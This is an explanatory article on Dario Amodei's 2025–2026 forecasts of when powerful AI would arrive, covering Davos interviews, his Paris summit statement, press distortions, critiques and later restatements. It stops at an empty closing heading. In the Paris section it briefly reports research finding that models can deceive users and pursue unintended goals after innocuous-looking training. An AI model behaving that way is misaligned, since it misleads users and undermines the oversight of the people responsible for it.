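# Dario Amodei's early-2025 AI timeline statements at Davos and the Paris AI Action Summit

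## What Amodei said at Davos in January 2025

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2025, he told interviewers that AI might be better than almost all humans at almost everything in about two to three years. In February, in a statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could possibly exist by 2026 or 2027. The press often stated these forecasts more firmly than he did.

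Amodei studied physics and then biophysics before moving into AI at the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014. He later worked at the research group Google Brain and became vice president of research at OpenAI. There, according to The Singju Post (2025), he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. He told Fortune (2023) that the group had stood out at OpenAI partly because its members believed so strongly that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better".

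### Scaling laws and powerful AI

AI researchers call the regularities behind that belief scaling laws. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei recalled noticing them at Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition. Each time he made the network larger, or trained it for longer on more data, it did better. He suspected that this was specific to speech, but changed his mind in 2017 because of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model. In 2020 he and his colleagues published measurements showing that a language model's error in predicting text falls by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in computing power, provided the model and its training data grow as well. Amodei compares computing power, model size and data to reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when one of them runs out. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said the team had first measured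 these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that they would continue for models costing up to $10 billion.

A scaling law predicts the error rate for a given amount of computing, but not the date on which a model becomes as good as a biologist. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told the investment firm Sixth Street in 2026 that the models get smarter at a predictable rate, but that Anthropic could not have named in advance the day they would cross a particular threshold. To estimate a date, Dario Amodei also extrapolates more loosely from past progress. On the podcast he said models had climbed in successive years from the level of a high-school student to an undergraduate and then towards a PhD, and he extended the line. He also cited SWE-bench, a test of real software-engineering tasks, where the best score had risen from 3 or 4%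 to about 50% in ten months. He admitted that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to show that the next two years will resemble the last ten. In 2023 he had also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that scale does not guarantee good values.

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published that October, described the system he expects further up the line. He calls it powerful AI, because he dislikes the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), and he gives it six properties:

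- In "pure intelligence" it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can settle open mathematical problems, and write a large program from nothing or a very good novel.
- It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through them it can order materials or direct an experiment, with more skill than the most capable humans.
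- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works through them alone, checking back when something is unclear.
- It has no body, though it can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expected clusters of that size by about 2027.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, as people do.

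He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is mostly about the five to ten years after such a system arrives, and he wrote only one sentence about when that might be. He thought it could come "as early as 2026", but that "there are also ways it could take much longer".

### The Wall Street Journal interview

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal interviewed Amodei on 21 January 2025 at Journal House, the newspaper's venue in Davos. He spoke about AI timelines twice in the interview, more firmly one time than the other.

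Amodei's firmer statement appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. He had long been unsure whether AI would surpass people at all. He said he still had doubts, but "that uncertainty is greatly reduced". He was "relatively confident" that the next two or three years would bring workplace models that start out as assistants and "gradually get better than us at almost everything". Longport's *Claude founder* (2025), a digest of his Davos interviews, adds that when he entered the field he had guessed this would happen in the 2020s, perhaps in the middle of the decade, and that his doubts had stayed considerable until three to six months before Davos.

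Most outlets quoted the other passage, and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* quotes it at length. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," Amodei said. He thought it "plausible it could be longer than that", though not "a whole bunch longer".

Two to three years from the interview is January 2027 to January 2028, though the second passage makes the end of that window less definite. Amodei didn't give a probability or a last date in either passage, and "relatively confident" could mean 60% or 90%. "Gradually" is also ambiguous. He may have meant that models would surpass people at almost everything within the window, or that models would appear within it and go on to surpass people later. The remark about 2027 favours the first reading, since there he was talking about when AI systems "are better than humans at almost everything".

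He also described two thresholds. He gave a rough date for the first, AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost everything", but said only that AI "better than all humans at everything, even robotics" would come "eventually". The two are far apart. A system that codes, writes and analyses better than 99 people in 100, but is worse at maths than the best mathematicians and cannot fold a shirt, might well pass the first threshold but would fail the second.

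Neither threshold quite matches the essay's description of powerful AI. Being better than almost all humans is a lower bar than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and the Davos wording leaves out weeks of unsupervised work and millions of fast copies. (On Amodei's account, the copies depend on hardware, and he had said on the podcast that the clusters would be big enough within two to three years "whether we have these super powerful AIs or not".) But the Davos phrase "almost everything" covers more than a list of intellectual fields. Anyone scoring the Davos forecast has to decide first which of these descriptions to use.

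In the same interview, Amodei made a more specific, nearer-term forecast about a "virtual collaborator" that Anthropic was working on, an assistant that would write and test code, draft documents, message colleagues and check in with its user every so often. "I do suspect, I'm not promising," he said, that a very strong version would come in 2025, perhaps in the first half.

Amodei also told Stern that in the short run he preferred AI that complements workers to AI that replaces them. According to Longport, he cited an economist's study which found that AI companies tend to deploy their products as replacements at first, but when they think harder they often find complementary uses that raise productivity more. He did not think AI's complementary role would last. Societies distribute wealth by paying people for their labour, he said, and labour is also "where they feel their sense of self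 worth". When AI undercuts that arrangement, "we're all going to have to sit down and figure it out". He did not propose a replacement for it. Several outlets picked up the line about self-worth, but losing it was probably not his greatest fear. On the podcast two months earlier, he had called himself "optimistic about meaning" and had worried more about economics and the concentration of power.

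### CNBC and the World Economic Forum

Amodei spoke to CNBC in the same week. CNBC's *Squawk Pod Reports from Davos* (2025), a podcast dated 24 January, is a thirteen-minute interview with the presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin. On 22 January, the software company Weights & Biases published *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, a summary of what is probably the same conversation. Amodei again gave a timeline of two to three years, this time for the "country of geniuses", and dismissed AGI as a "marketing term".

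CNBC also raised the worry that AI was "hitting a wall", meaning that bigger models no longer brought much improvement. Amodei replied that experts had announced walls many times in his ten years in the field. He compared progress to a river that meets stones and either wears them away or flows round them. The writer at Weights & Biases took this as his strongest expression of confidence yet that AI was close to matching or passing people across a wide range of tasks, but Amodei's own phrase in the Journal interview, "relatively confident", is milder.

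He had made a longer version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Sceptics once held that a model could learn grammar but not meaning, then that it could manage a sentence but not a paragraph. By late 2024 they objected that the training data would run out and that models could not reason. Amodei took the data problem seriously, because much of the internet is repetitive or poor, and he listed two ways round it. Models can generate their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did when it went from no ability at Go to above human level by playing itself. They can also learn by working through problems at length, as the new reasoning models did. He did not see money as a barrier either. He estimated that the leading models of 2024 cost roughly $1 billion each and expected companies to be aiming for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

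Amodei's river image leaves out a possibility he conceded in the same podcast, that models might simply stop improving "for a reason we don't understand". Obstacles have given way for a decade, which is decent evidence that the next one will too, but this evidence comes from people who had not yet seen progress slow.

The World Economic Forum (2025) reported Amodei as saying on its own programme that AI could achieve a century of scientific progress in five or ten years. In the essay, he gives the same five to ten years but counts them from when powerful AI exists. The Forum's one-sentence version leaves out that starting point, so a reader could easily count from 2025. If powerful AI arrived in the window he gave the Journal, the century of progress would be complete between early 2032 and early 2038.

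Amodei's figure for the length of that period, which he called "just an instinct", is a compromise between two views he rejects. Some people expect smarter models to build still smarter ones so fast that every possible technology arrives within days. Amodei answers that experiments and hardware take time, that complex systems are hard to predict at any level of intelligence, and that new drugs still have to go through clinical trials. He describes the economist Tyler Cowen as expecting radical change to take 50 or 100 years because institutions adopt new tools slowly. Amodei has more sympathy for this view, but he thinks competition and a few determined people inside each organisation will make the change happen sooner.

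Amodei also spoke with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. Zurich's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists export controls, energy and living to 150 among their subjects. When he returned to Davos in January 2026, the moderator began by asking whether he stood by his timeline, according to a transcript at A Letter a Day.

### What the headlines did to the forecast

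Most of the coverage drew on the Journal interview, and several outlets printed Amodei's hedges under headlines that omitted them. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) is typical. Its second quoted paragraph opens with Amodei saying he doesn't know whether it will be 2027. If "by 2027" means before that year begins, the headline's date is earlier than the whole window he gave. If it means by the end of 2027, the date is within the window, but the headline presents a year he was unsure of as a deadline. The headline also softened his claim from "almost everything" to "most tasks".

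ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* went further and altered the quotation. Its headline said AI would be smarter than humans "as of 2027", and its text said Amodei does not expect it to take "much longer than 2027". It omitted his remark that it could plausibly take longer. TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'* gave three years, the outer edge of his window, but described him as speaking "confidently", omitting his qualifier "relatively".

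Other changes affected what AI was predicted to do, which matters more than an error of a year in the date. Windows Central's headline placed "even robotics" within three years, although Amodei had put robotics in the undated second stage. A later Windows Central article introduced the same quotation by saying that AI "could be smarter than all humans by next year", a date Amodei never gave for the second threshold. Rusanov (2025), in *Will replace people almost everywhere*, a piece for the Ukrainian site ITC, wrote of AI replacing people, whereas Amodei had spoken of it being better than them and, in the same interview, had argued for complementing them in the short run. At least one source understated his prediction. A page at Choate, an American school, describes him in the video as predicting "human-level intelligence" within a few years.

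When asked for a date in an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said he was "not at all confident" and predicted that anyone who clipped the answer would "crop out the thing I just said" and keep only 2026 or 2027. Windows Central ended its Davos article by saying that he had predicted AGI for 2026 or 2027 by extrapolating curves. It left out his lack of confidence and used the term "AGI", which he avoids.

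### Was it a sales pitch?

Anthropic was then raising $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion, and investors would pay more if they believed its AI would soon outperform almost everyone at almost everything. In *Politico*, a March 2025 blog post about that outlet's interview with Anthropic's Jack Clark, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such talk, especially from AI labs "both raising money and trying to influence US technical policy". He made a partial exception for Clark, whose newsletter he admires. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei said he had written so little about AI's benefits partly because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, and added that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul.

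Amodei's earlier statements suggest that he didn't choose the date to excite investors. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model that seems like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation might be two or three years off. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in November he said 2026 or 2027. At Davos he said 2027, and possibly later. He was therefore already giving similar dates before the funding round, and if anything his estimate had since moved later, which would make it less exciting to investors.

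Amodei's 2023 and 2025 predictions seem consistent, though a critic could object that the arrival was two or three years away both times and so is not getting any closer. Cody_Fenwick, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered a version of this objection and found the 2023 interview consistent with the Paris statement, because a passable hour of conversation and a country of geniuses are different achievements that can have different dates, and because Amodei signalled uncertainty both times. The same reasoning applies to Davos, where the bar was also far above an hour of good conversation.

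His confidence is harder to defend than his date. In November he was "not at all confident", and ten weeks later he was "relatively confident". Better models may not explain the change, because he already had the evidence he usually cites, the jump on SWE-bench and the new reasoning models, when he used it on the podcast in November. According to Longport, his doubts shrank three to six months before Davos, between July and October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in November. The change may partly reflect a difference in subject, since the November question concerned Nobel-level AI and the Davos bar was lower. Both phrases also come from unscripted conversation, so they are weak evidence of a change in his confidence.

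A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had decided to speak more openly. Clark announced that in 2025 he and the company would be "more forthright about our views on AI", especially about its speed. Amodei later told CMSWire that as more powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly". If so, the change from November to January was partly one of tone. Anthropic was also seeking money in those months, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered.

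The strongest point in Amodei's favour is that his underlying belief is older than Anthropic. He formed it at Baidu, when he had no company to sell, and held it at OpenAI before most of the field did. He therefore probably meant what he said at Davos, though a sincere extrapolation can still be wrong. The commercial interest has since grown. Fortune reported in a September 2026 headline that Anthropic was heading towards a stock-market flotation at $2 trillion, more than thirty times the valuation it was seeking when he spoke to Stern.

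## The Paris summit statement of February 2025

Three weeks after the Journal interview, Amodei put a forecast in writing in a statement on the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of government summits on AI, after Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley Park summit, hosted by Britain, had focused on safety and had only about 100 participants. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, describes the Paris meeting as a deliberate change of focus. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about adoption and opportunity. More than 1,000 people came, and France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments.

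The summit closed with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The Americans reportedly disliked its multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government agreed with much of the text but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and neglected harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reason in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. The Oxford academics Tasioulas,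 Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, attributed Britain's refusal partly to a wish to stay aligned with Washington.

### What Amodei asked for

Anthropic published Amodei's statement the same week. He thanked the French government, warned that "time is short", and named three issues he wanted at the top of the next summit's agenda.

Amodei's first demand was that democracies should lead in AI, so that authoritarian states cannot use it to establish military dominance. He wanted governments to pay much more attention to the supply chain (chips, chipmaking equipment, and cybersecurity). He also wanted democracies to use AI judiciously to defend themselves. He cited no study to support this demand.

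He gave more evidence for his second point, which concerned security. He distinguished misuse, for example by a terrorist group seeking a biological or nuclear weapon, from the danger of powerful AI systems acting on their own. He supported both concerns with a scientific report by nearly 100 experts, published just before the summit, which covers catastrophic misuse and "loss of control". He also cited Anthropic's finding that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after training that looks innocuous. More than 16 AI companies had by then committed to safety and security plans. Amodei wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and help measure dangerous capabilities, with outside evaluators taking part.

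Amodei's third concern was the economy. He wrote that a country of geniuses "could represent the largest change to the global labor market in human history". His evidence was the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company had launched that week to track what people use Claude for and whether it helps with their tasks or automates them. He asked governments to do similar monitoring with their greater resources, and "eventually" to pass policies that share the gains. That is a mild request if the largest labour-market change in history might be two years away. He had also told Stern at Davos that he expected the disruption, and had no replacement for wages to offer there either.

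All of this evidence concerns what AI might do to people or how they already use it. Amodei cited no evidence for the date, although the urgency of all three demands depends on that date.

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the documents support this criticism on security. At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the level at which a model's risks would become severe, and to develop proposals before Paris. *Leaked*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, printed a draft of the declaration a week early and found no such thresholds in it and no plan for producing them. Transformer later reported that the final text was identical. *Paris AI Summit summary*, by the computer scientist Knott, points out that the declaration does not mention the experts' report on which Amodei relied. The criticism is less fair on jobs, because the signatories agreed to set up a network of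 observatories to study AI's effects on work, which is close to the monitoring Amodei wanted. His demand for a democratic lead was unlikely to be included in any text that China would also sign.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In a single sentence, Amodei forecast that AI's capabilities would be "best thought of as akin to" a new state full of highly intelligent people, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The "country of geniuses" was his shorthand for powerful AI, which he had described in October as millions of fast copies of a Nobel-level system. He did not repeat the six properties from that description in the statement, and two people could easily disagree about whether an AI fits the comparison.

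"Possibly" commits Amodei to very little. Read strictly, it means only that the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is above zero, which no outcome could refute. "Almost certainly" commits him to more, because events could count against it.

Some numbers show how the two fit together. They are an illustration and not Amodei's. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance by the end of 2027, and "almost certainly" means 95% by the end of 2030. The years 2028 to 2030 then account for the 70 percentage points in between. If 2027 ends with no country of geniuses, the 25% of cases in which it came early drop out, 75% remain, and the chance of arrival in the next three years is 0.70/0.75, or 93%. If "possibly" means 50%, the answer is 0.45/0.50, or 90%. Someone who held either view would therefore enter 2028 nearly as sure of 2030 as before. (That is if the only news is that powerful AI has not arrived.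 How close the models have come by then could move the figure a good deal further, in either direction.)

The same numbers also imply a sudden jump in the yearly odds. A 25% chance spread evenly from the summit to the end of 2027 is roughly 10% a year, while 93% over the following three years is about 60% a year. Amodei didn't explain this rise. He could perhaps have pointed to hardware, since he expected clusters big enough for millions of copies only by about 2027. A reader who finds the jump implausible has reason to suspect that by "possibly" he meant well above 25%, or that "almost certainly" was too strong. If "possibly" meant 50%, the yearly odds would rise much less steeply, from about 21% to 54%.

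The 2030 limit was also firmer than what he had written four months earlier. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had allowed that powerful AI "could take much longer" than 2026, and at Davos he gave no latest date. He presumably chose his words carefully in both the essay and the written Paris statement, so the difference between them is better evidence of growing confidence than an interview remark would be. But he wrote the essay for general readers and the statement for governments he wanted to hurry, which may explain some of the difference.

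He was less guarded two weeks later on *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. The blogger Reece (2025) transcribed the passage. Amodei said that people would look back in 2026 and 2027, and "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools." He added that he didn't want to look like one himself. The remark suggests that his private odds of powerful AI by 2027 were not low, because if it were merely possible, the complacent would have a fair chance of looking sensible that year. He may also have meant only that AI would be impressive enough by then to embarrass them.

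### How others reported the forecast

As after Davos, press coverage dropped Amodei's hedge. VentureBeat reported in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns* that AI "will match" a country of geniuses "by 2026". The headline replaced "possibly" with "will", used the earlier of his two years and omitted 2030, which VentureBeat mentioned only further down. The article also used the term "superintelligent AI", which Amodei had not used in the statement.

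Several of the people who shortened the forecast shared his sense of urgency. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* kept the 2030 limit but had him predicting "human-level AI by 2027", which is a firmer date for a lesser achievement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, wrote that the heads of two leading AI companies had told the world AGI would "likely" come in 2026 or 2027. Their case for urgency did not need the stronger wording, because even a one-in-four chance of something this disruptive within three years would be a good reason for governments to prepare.

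The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* omitted the forecast and reported the statement as a criticism of Europe's plans. Amodei had not mentioned Europe or the EU, and he addressed his call for "greater focus and urgency" to everyone at the summit.

### Which opportunity did the summit miss?

Many others also thought the summit had failed, but they disagreed about what it should have done. Safety advocates were harsher than Amodei. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Transformer that the declaration's silence on catastrophic risk was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought "missed opportunity" far too polite and argued in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that governments were destroying the groundwork for cooperation, not just neglecting it. The forecaster Wildeford,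 in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, was glad that the US and UK had refused to sign. In Euronews (2025), Jessica Galissaire attributed the text's weakness to the number of countries drafting it, since they settle on the smallest common denominator, which often means platitudes.

Tasioulas and colleagues also saw a missed opportunity, but for nearly the opposite reasons to Amodei's. They welcomed the shift from "AI safety" and existential threats to work, human rights and sustainability, but regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, was even happier to see the old agenda go.

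Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, objected to what they called the "false urgency of the global AI arms race". They wrote that companies and governments set the terms of this race in closed-door conversations while a handful of firms control the infrastructure. In their view, companies say "time is short" when they want the public to stop asking who benefits. This objection weakens Amodei's first demand, since asking democracies to stay ahead does encourage a race. It applies less to his second demand, because enforced transparency and outside testing would constrain Anthropic too, and they are needed sooner if he is right about the dates. Whether the urgency is false depends on whether the forecast is accurate, and Kak and Myers West's suspicion of the people making it isn't enough to determine that.

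JD Vance, the American vice president, raised a related suspicion from the other side of politics, telling the summit that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Mowshowitz replied that the largest technology companies had consistently fought such rules, in public and in private, and that even Anthropic's support for them had been lukewarm. His reply addresses the idea of a general plot by big companies, but Anthropic could still gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *The Paris AI Summit*, asked the more basic question of what exactly Anthropic and the other companies there meant by "AI safety". Amodei's statement partly answers this, since it lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy as the capabilities he wanted measured.

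### Wolf and LeCun on the "country of geniuses"

In March two well-known AI researchers attacked the idea of the country of geniuses itself. One was Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continue. *The Einstein AI model* starts from Wolf's own career. He was a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, but as a PhD student he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, unable to invent what was not already in a book. He thinks people are wrong to picture Einstein as a scaled-up good student. Copernicus had to propose something that contradicted everything he had learned, or in machine-learning terms his whole training dataset. The hardest AI tests of the time, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of questions with known answers, so a high score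 on them shows only a better student.

Wolf was responding to the October essay, and he disputed its claims about science more than its predicted date. He accepts Amodei's premise that a few rare discoveries account for most scientific progress, but disagrees that more intelligence produces more of them. VentureBeat's report on the dispute quotes Amodei's essay as saying that "the returns to intelligence are high for these discoveries".

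The best reply to Wolf starts from his own claim that models are obedient because companies aim to build compliant assistants. A company could train for something else. Millions of copies could also pursue many unpromising questions, though somebody would still have to recognise the good ones. Wolf's examples also vary a lot in difficulty. Heliocentrism and special relativity are among the greatest ideas in history, but he also counts the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, for editing genes, and he puts the rate of such shifts at one or two a year. Finding a new use for a known mechanism seems much better suited to a system that has read everything. Wolf countered that language models had already read everything and had not yet connected any previously unrelated facts into new knowledge.

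He expected AI to soon produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', but said this would not change his mind. Nor would "move 37", the famous Go move by a DeepMind program, because it solved a problem that the rules of the game had already defined. He said that matching Einstein would mean inventing Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025) that June. He suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it cannot have read about, to see whether it produces the right questions. He admitted this would be hard to do because models are trained on almost everything.

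Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, called the country of geniuses "complete BS" on the Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025). Large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, learn to produce text that fits the statistics of their training data. In his view that makes them very good at retrieval, poor at solving new problems and worse at choosing which problems to solve. Real reasoning, he said, means searching through possible solutions for one that works, and people do this in a mental model without using words. For example, a person can imagine a cube, turn it 90 degrees and see that it looks the same. Language models have no such search built in. Engineers can add one by having the model generate many answers and a second system pick the best, but LeCun compared this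 to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and keeping whatever runs. He also thought that companies had nearly used up the public internet's text, some 10 to 100 trillion tokens (word fragments), and that buying or generating more brought diminishing returns.

At another event in Paris that February, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described an alternative in which systems build a model of the world from video and other sensory input, then use it to plan. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released that June, was a step in this direction. After training on more than a million hours of video and under 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, though this is still far from what a scientist can do.

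Amodei's side could reply that a clumsy search may be good enough. If computing is cheap and a machine can check the answers, as it can with code or formal proofs, a model can generate thousands of attempts, keep the ones that work and learn from them. Amodei also gave this as his answer to the shortage of text, citing AlphaGo Zero as an example. The method helps much less when no one can check the answer quickly, as with the choice of a research question, and LeCun and Wolf have a stronger case there. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether skills that a model learns on checkable problems carry over to other problems.

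LeCun's argument was also narrower than his language suggested. He denied that scaling up language models would produce human-level AI, whereas Amodei had forecast what AI systems would do by a certain date, however people built them. LeCun ruled out human-level AI "within the next two years", which contradicts the weak half of the Paris forecast for most of its window. He said less about the strong half. He thought machines would eventually solve new problems and even ask good questions, but that getting the new approach to work "may take years", and he gave no date that would exclude 2030. He still held his view of language models in April 2026, when, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience that they "fool us into thinking they are smart".

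## How the forecast was restated and challenged, March 2025 to autumn 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) recommendations for a national AI action plan, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post about the submission, it wrote more firmly that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic attributed that sentence to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The post dropped his hedges, as the press had been doing since Davos. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the mismatch between the post and the essay that November in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

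In the submission, Anthropic also predicted that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029. That is almost two years earlier than the limit Amodei had set in Paris, and Anthropic left out his "almost certainly". Greenblatt took the prediction to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by that date. He thought it probably also implied a fairly high probability by mid-2027, but noted that someone could believe the prediction and still give powerful AI only a 25% chance by early 2027.

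Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like the early-2027 forecast. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at the company who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of its staff had only somewhat longer timelines.

### Amodei's restatements in 2026

When Amodei returned to Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes asked whether he stood by his Paris forecast. She left out his "possibly", saying he had predicted that "we'll have" a Nobel-level model by 2026 or 2027, and he didn't correct her. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said it was hard to know exactly when, but "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off". Later in the session he said AI might be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that".

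He also described the mechanism he had in mind, a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which arrives sooner and helps more. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job end to end. After that, the pace would depend on how much of the process AI cannot speed up, such as making chips and completing training runs. He could easily imagine this taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer. This loop would help explain why the Paris wording implied such a steep rise in the yearly odds after 2027.

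Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was on stage with Amodei and kept to his own estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He said that a machine can check answers in coding and mathematics, but that testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require a slow experiment. Like Wolf, he also thought that models could not yet come up with the question or the theory. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline because the world needed the time, and acknowledged that "it's possible he's just right and I'm just wrong".

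Later that month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei came as close as he has to giving a spread of probabilities. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, though it could be "considerably further out". He presented the one-to-two-year estimate as something he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but his earliest date there was 2026, and one to two years from January 2026 is 2027 or the very start of 2028. Press coverage made the forecast sound more certain than a "decent chance". Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses was a year or two away.

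In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is as wide as most of the forecast ranges he has given. He added that he might not have predicted how far coding would advance ahead of other skills.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was "likely" if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". By September he no longer offered a date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. He wanted "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", so he evidently believed that models had not yet reached those levels.

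| Date and place | Wording | Implied window |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, OSTP submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest |
| March 2025, Anthropic blog post | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Late 2026 to spring 2027 |
| January 2026, Davos | "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer" | January 2027 to January 2028, or a little later |
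| January 2026, essay on risks | "decent chance" in one to two years, "very strong chance" in the next few | January 2027 to January 2028, then a few years more |
| June 2026, essay on policy | "likely" after "a year or two" more of scaling | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| September 2026, essay on slowing down | "an extra year or two" before critical capability | No date |

Amodei's Davos forecast kept the same dates from one meeting to the next. Two to three years from January 2025 and one to two years from January 2026 both mean January 2027 to January 2028, though the later claim was slightly stronger, with "everything" in place of "almost everything". His forecast for powerful AI slipped between Paris and June 2026. The earliest date moved from some time in 2026 to the middle of 2027, and the latest from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028. Some of that slip may be only apparent, because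 in Paris he was saying when powerful AI was possible and in June when it was likely, which should be later. Both forecasts were well within his 2030 limit. The predicted date was two or three years away in 2023 and 2025 and one or two years away by January 2026, but it was no closer in June.

Amodei's call to slow down makes his forecast harder to score. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment. Anthropic had also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Delays of weeks hardly matter for a forecast with a year-long window, but an industry-wide slowdown of a year or two could push powerful AI past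 2027 even if Amodei's extrapolation had been right. Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop in November, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei also said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, around March 2026. He didn't specify whose code he meant.

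Greenblatt believed in November that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. AI was probably writing a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, and a larger share of their throwaway scripts. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing "much of the code" at Anthropic, and in June that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". The forecast was too early for the industry as a whole, and even at the leading companies "most" is less than "essentially all". It was right about the direction of change, since models could barely write a line of code a few years before.

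The share of code that Claude writes is a rather weak test of the larger forecast. Anthropic's employees estimated in autumn 2025 that Claude made them only 20 to 40% faster, although it was writing so much of their code. An engineer also has to decide what to build, test it, run it and fix it, and Amodei wrote in January that writing all the code and doing the whole job are "very different things". His Davos forecast about the whole job is a better intermediate test, and its window runs from July 2026 to January 2027.

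### Greenblatt's test

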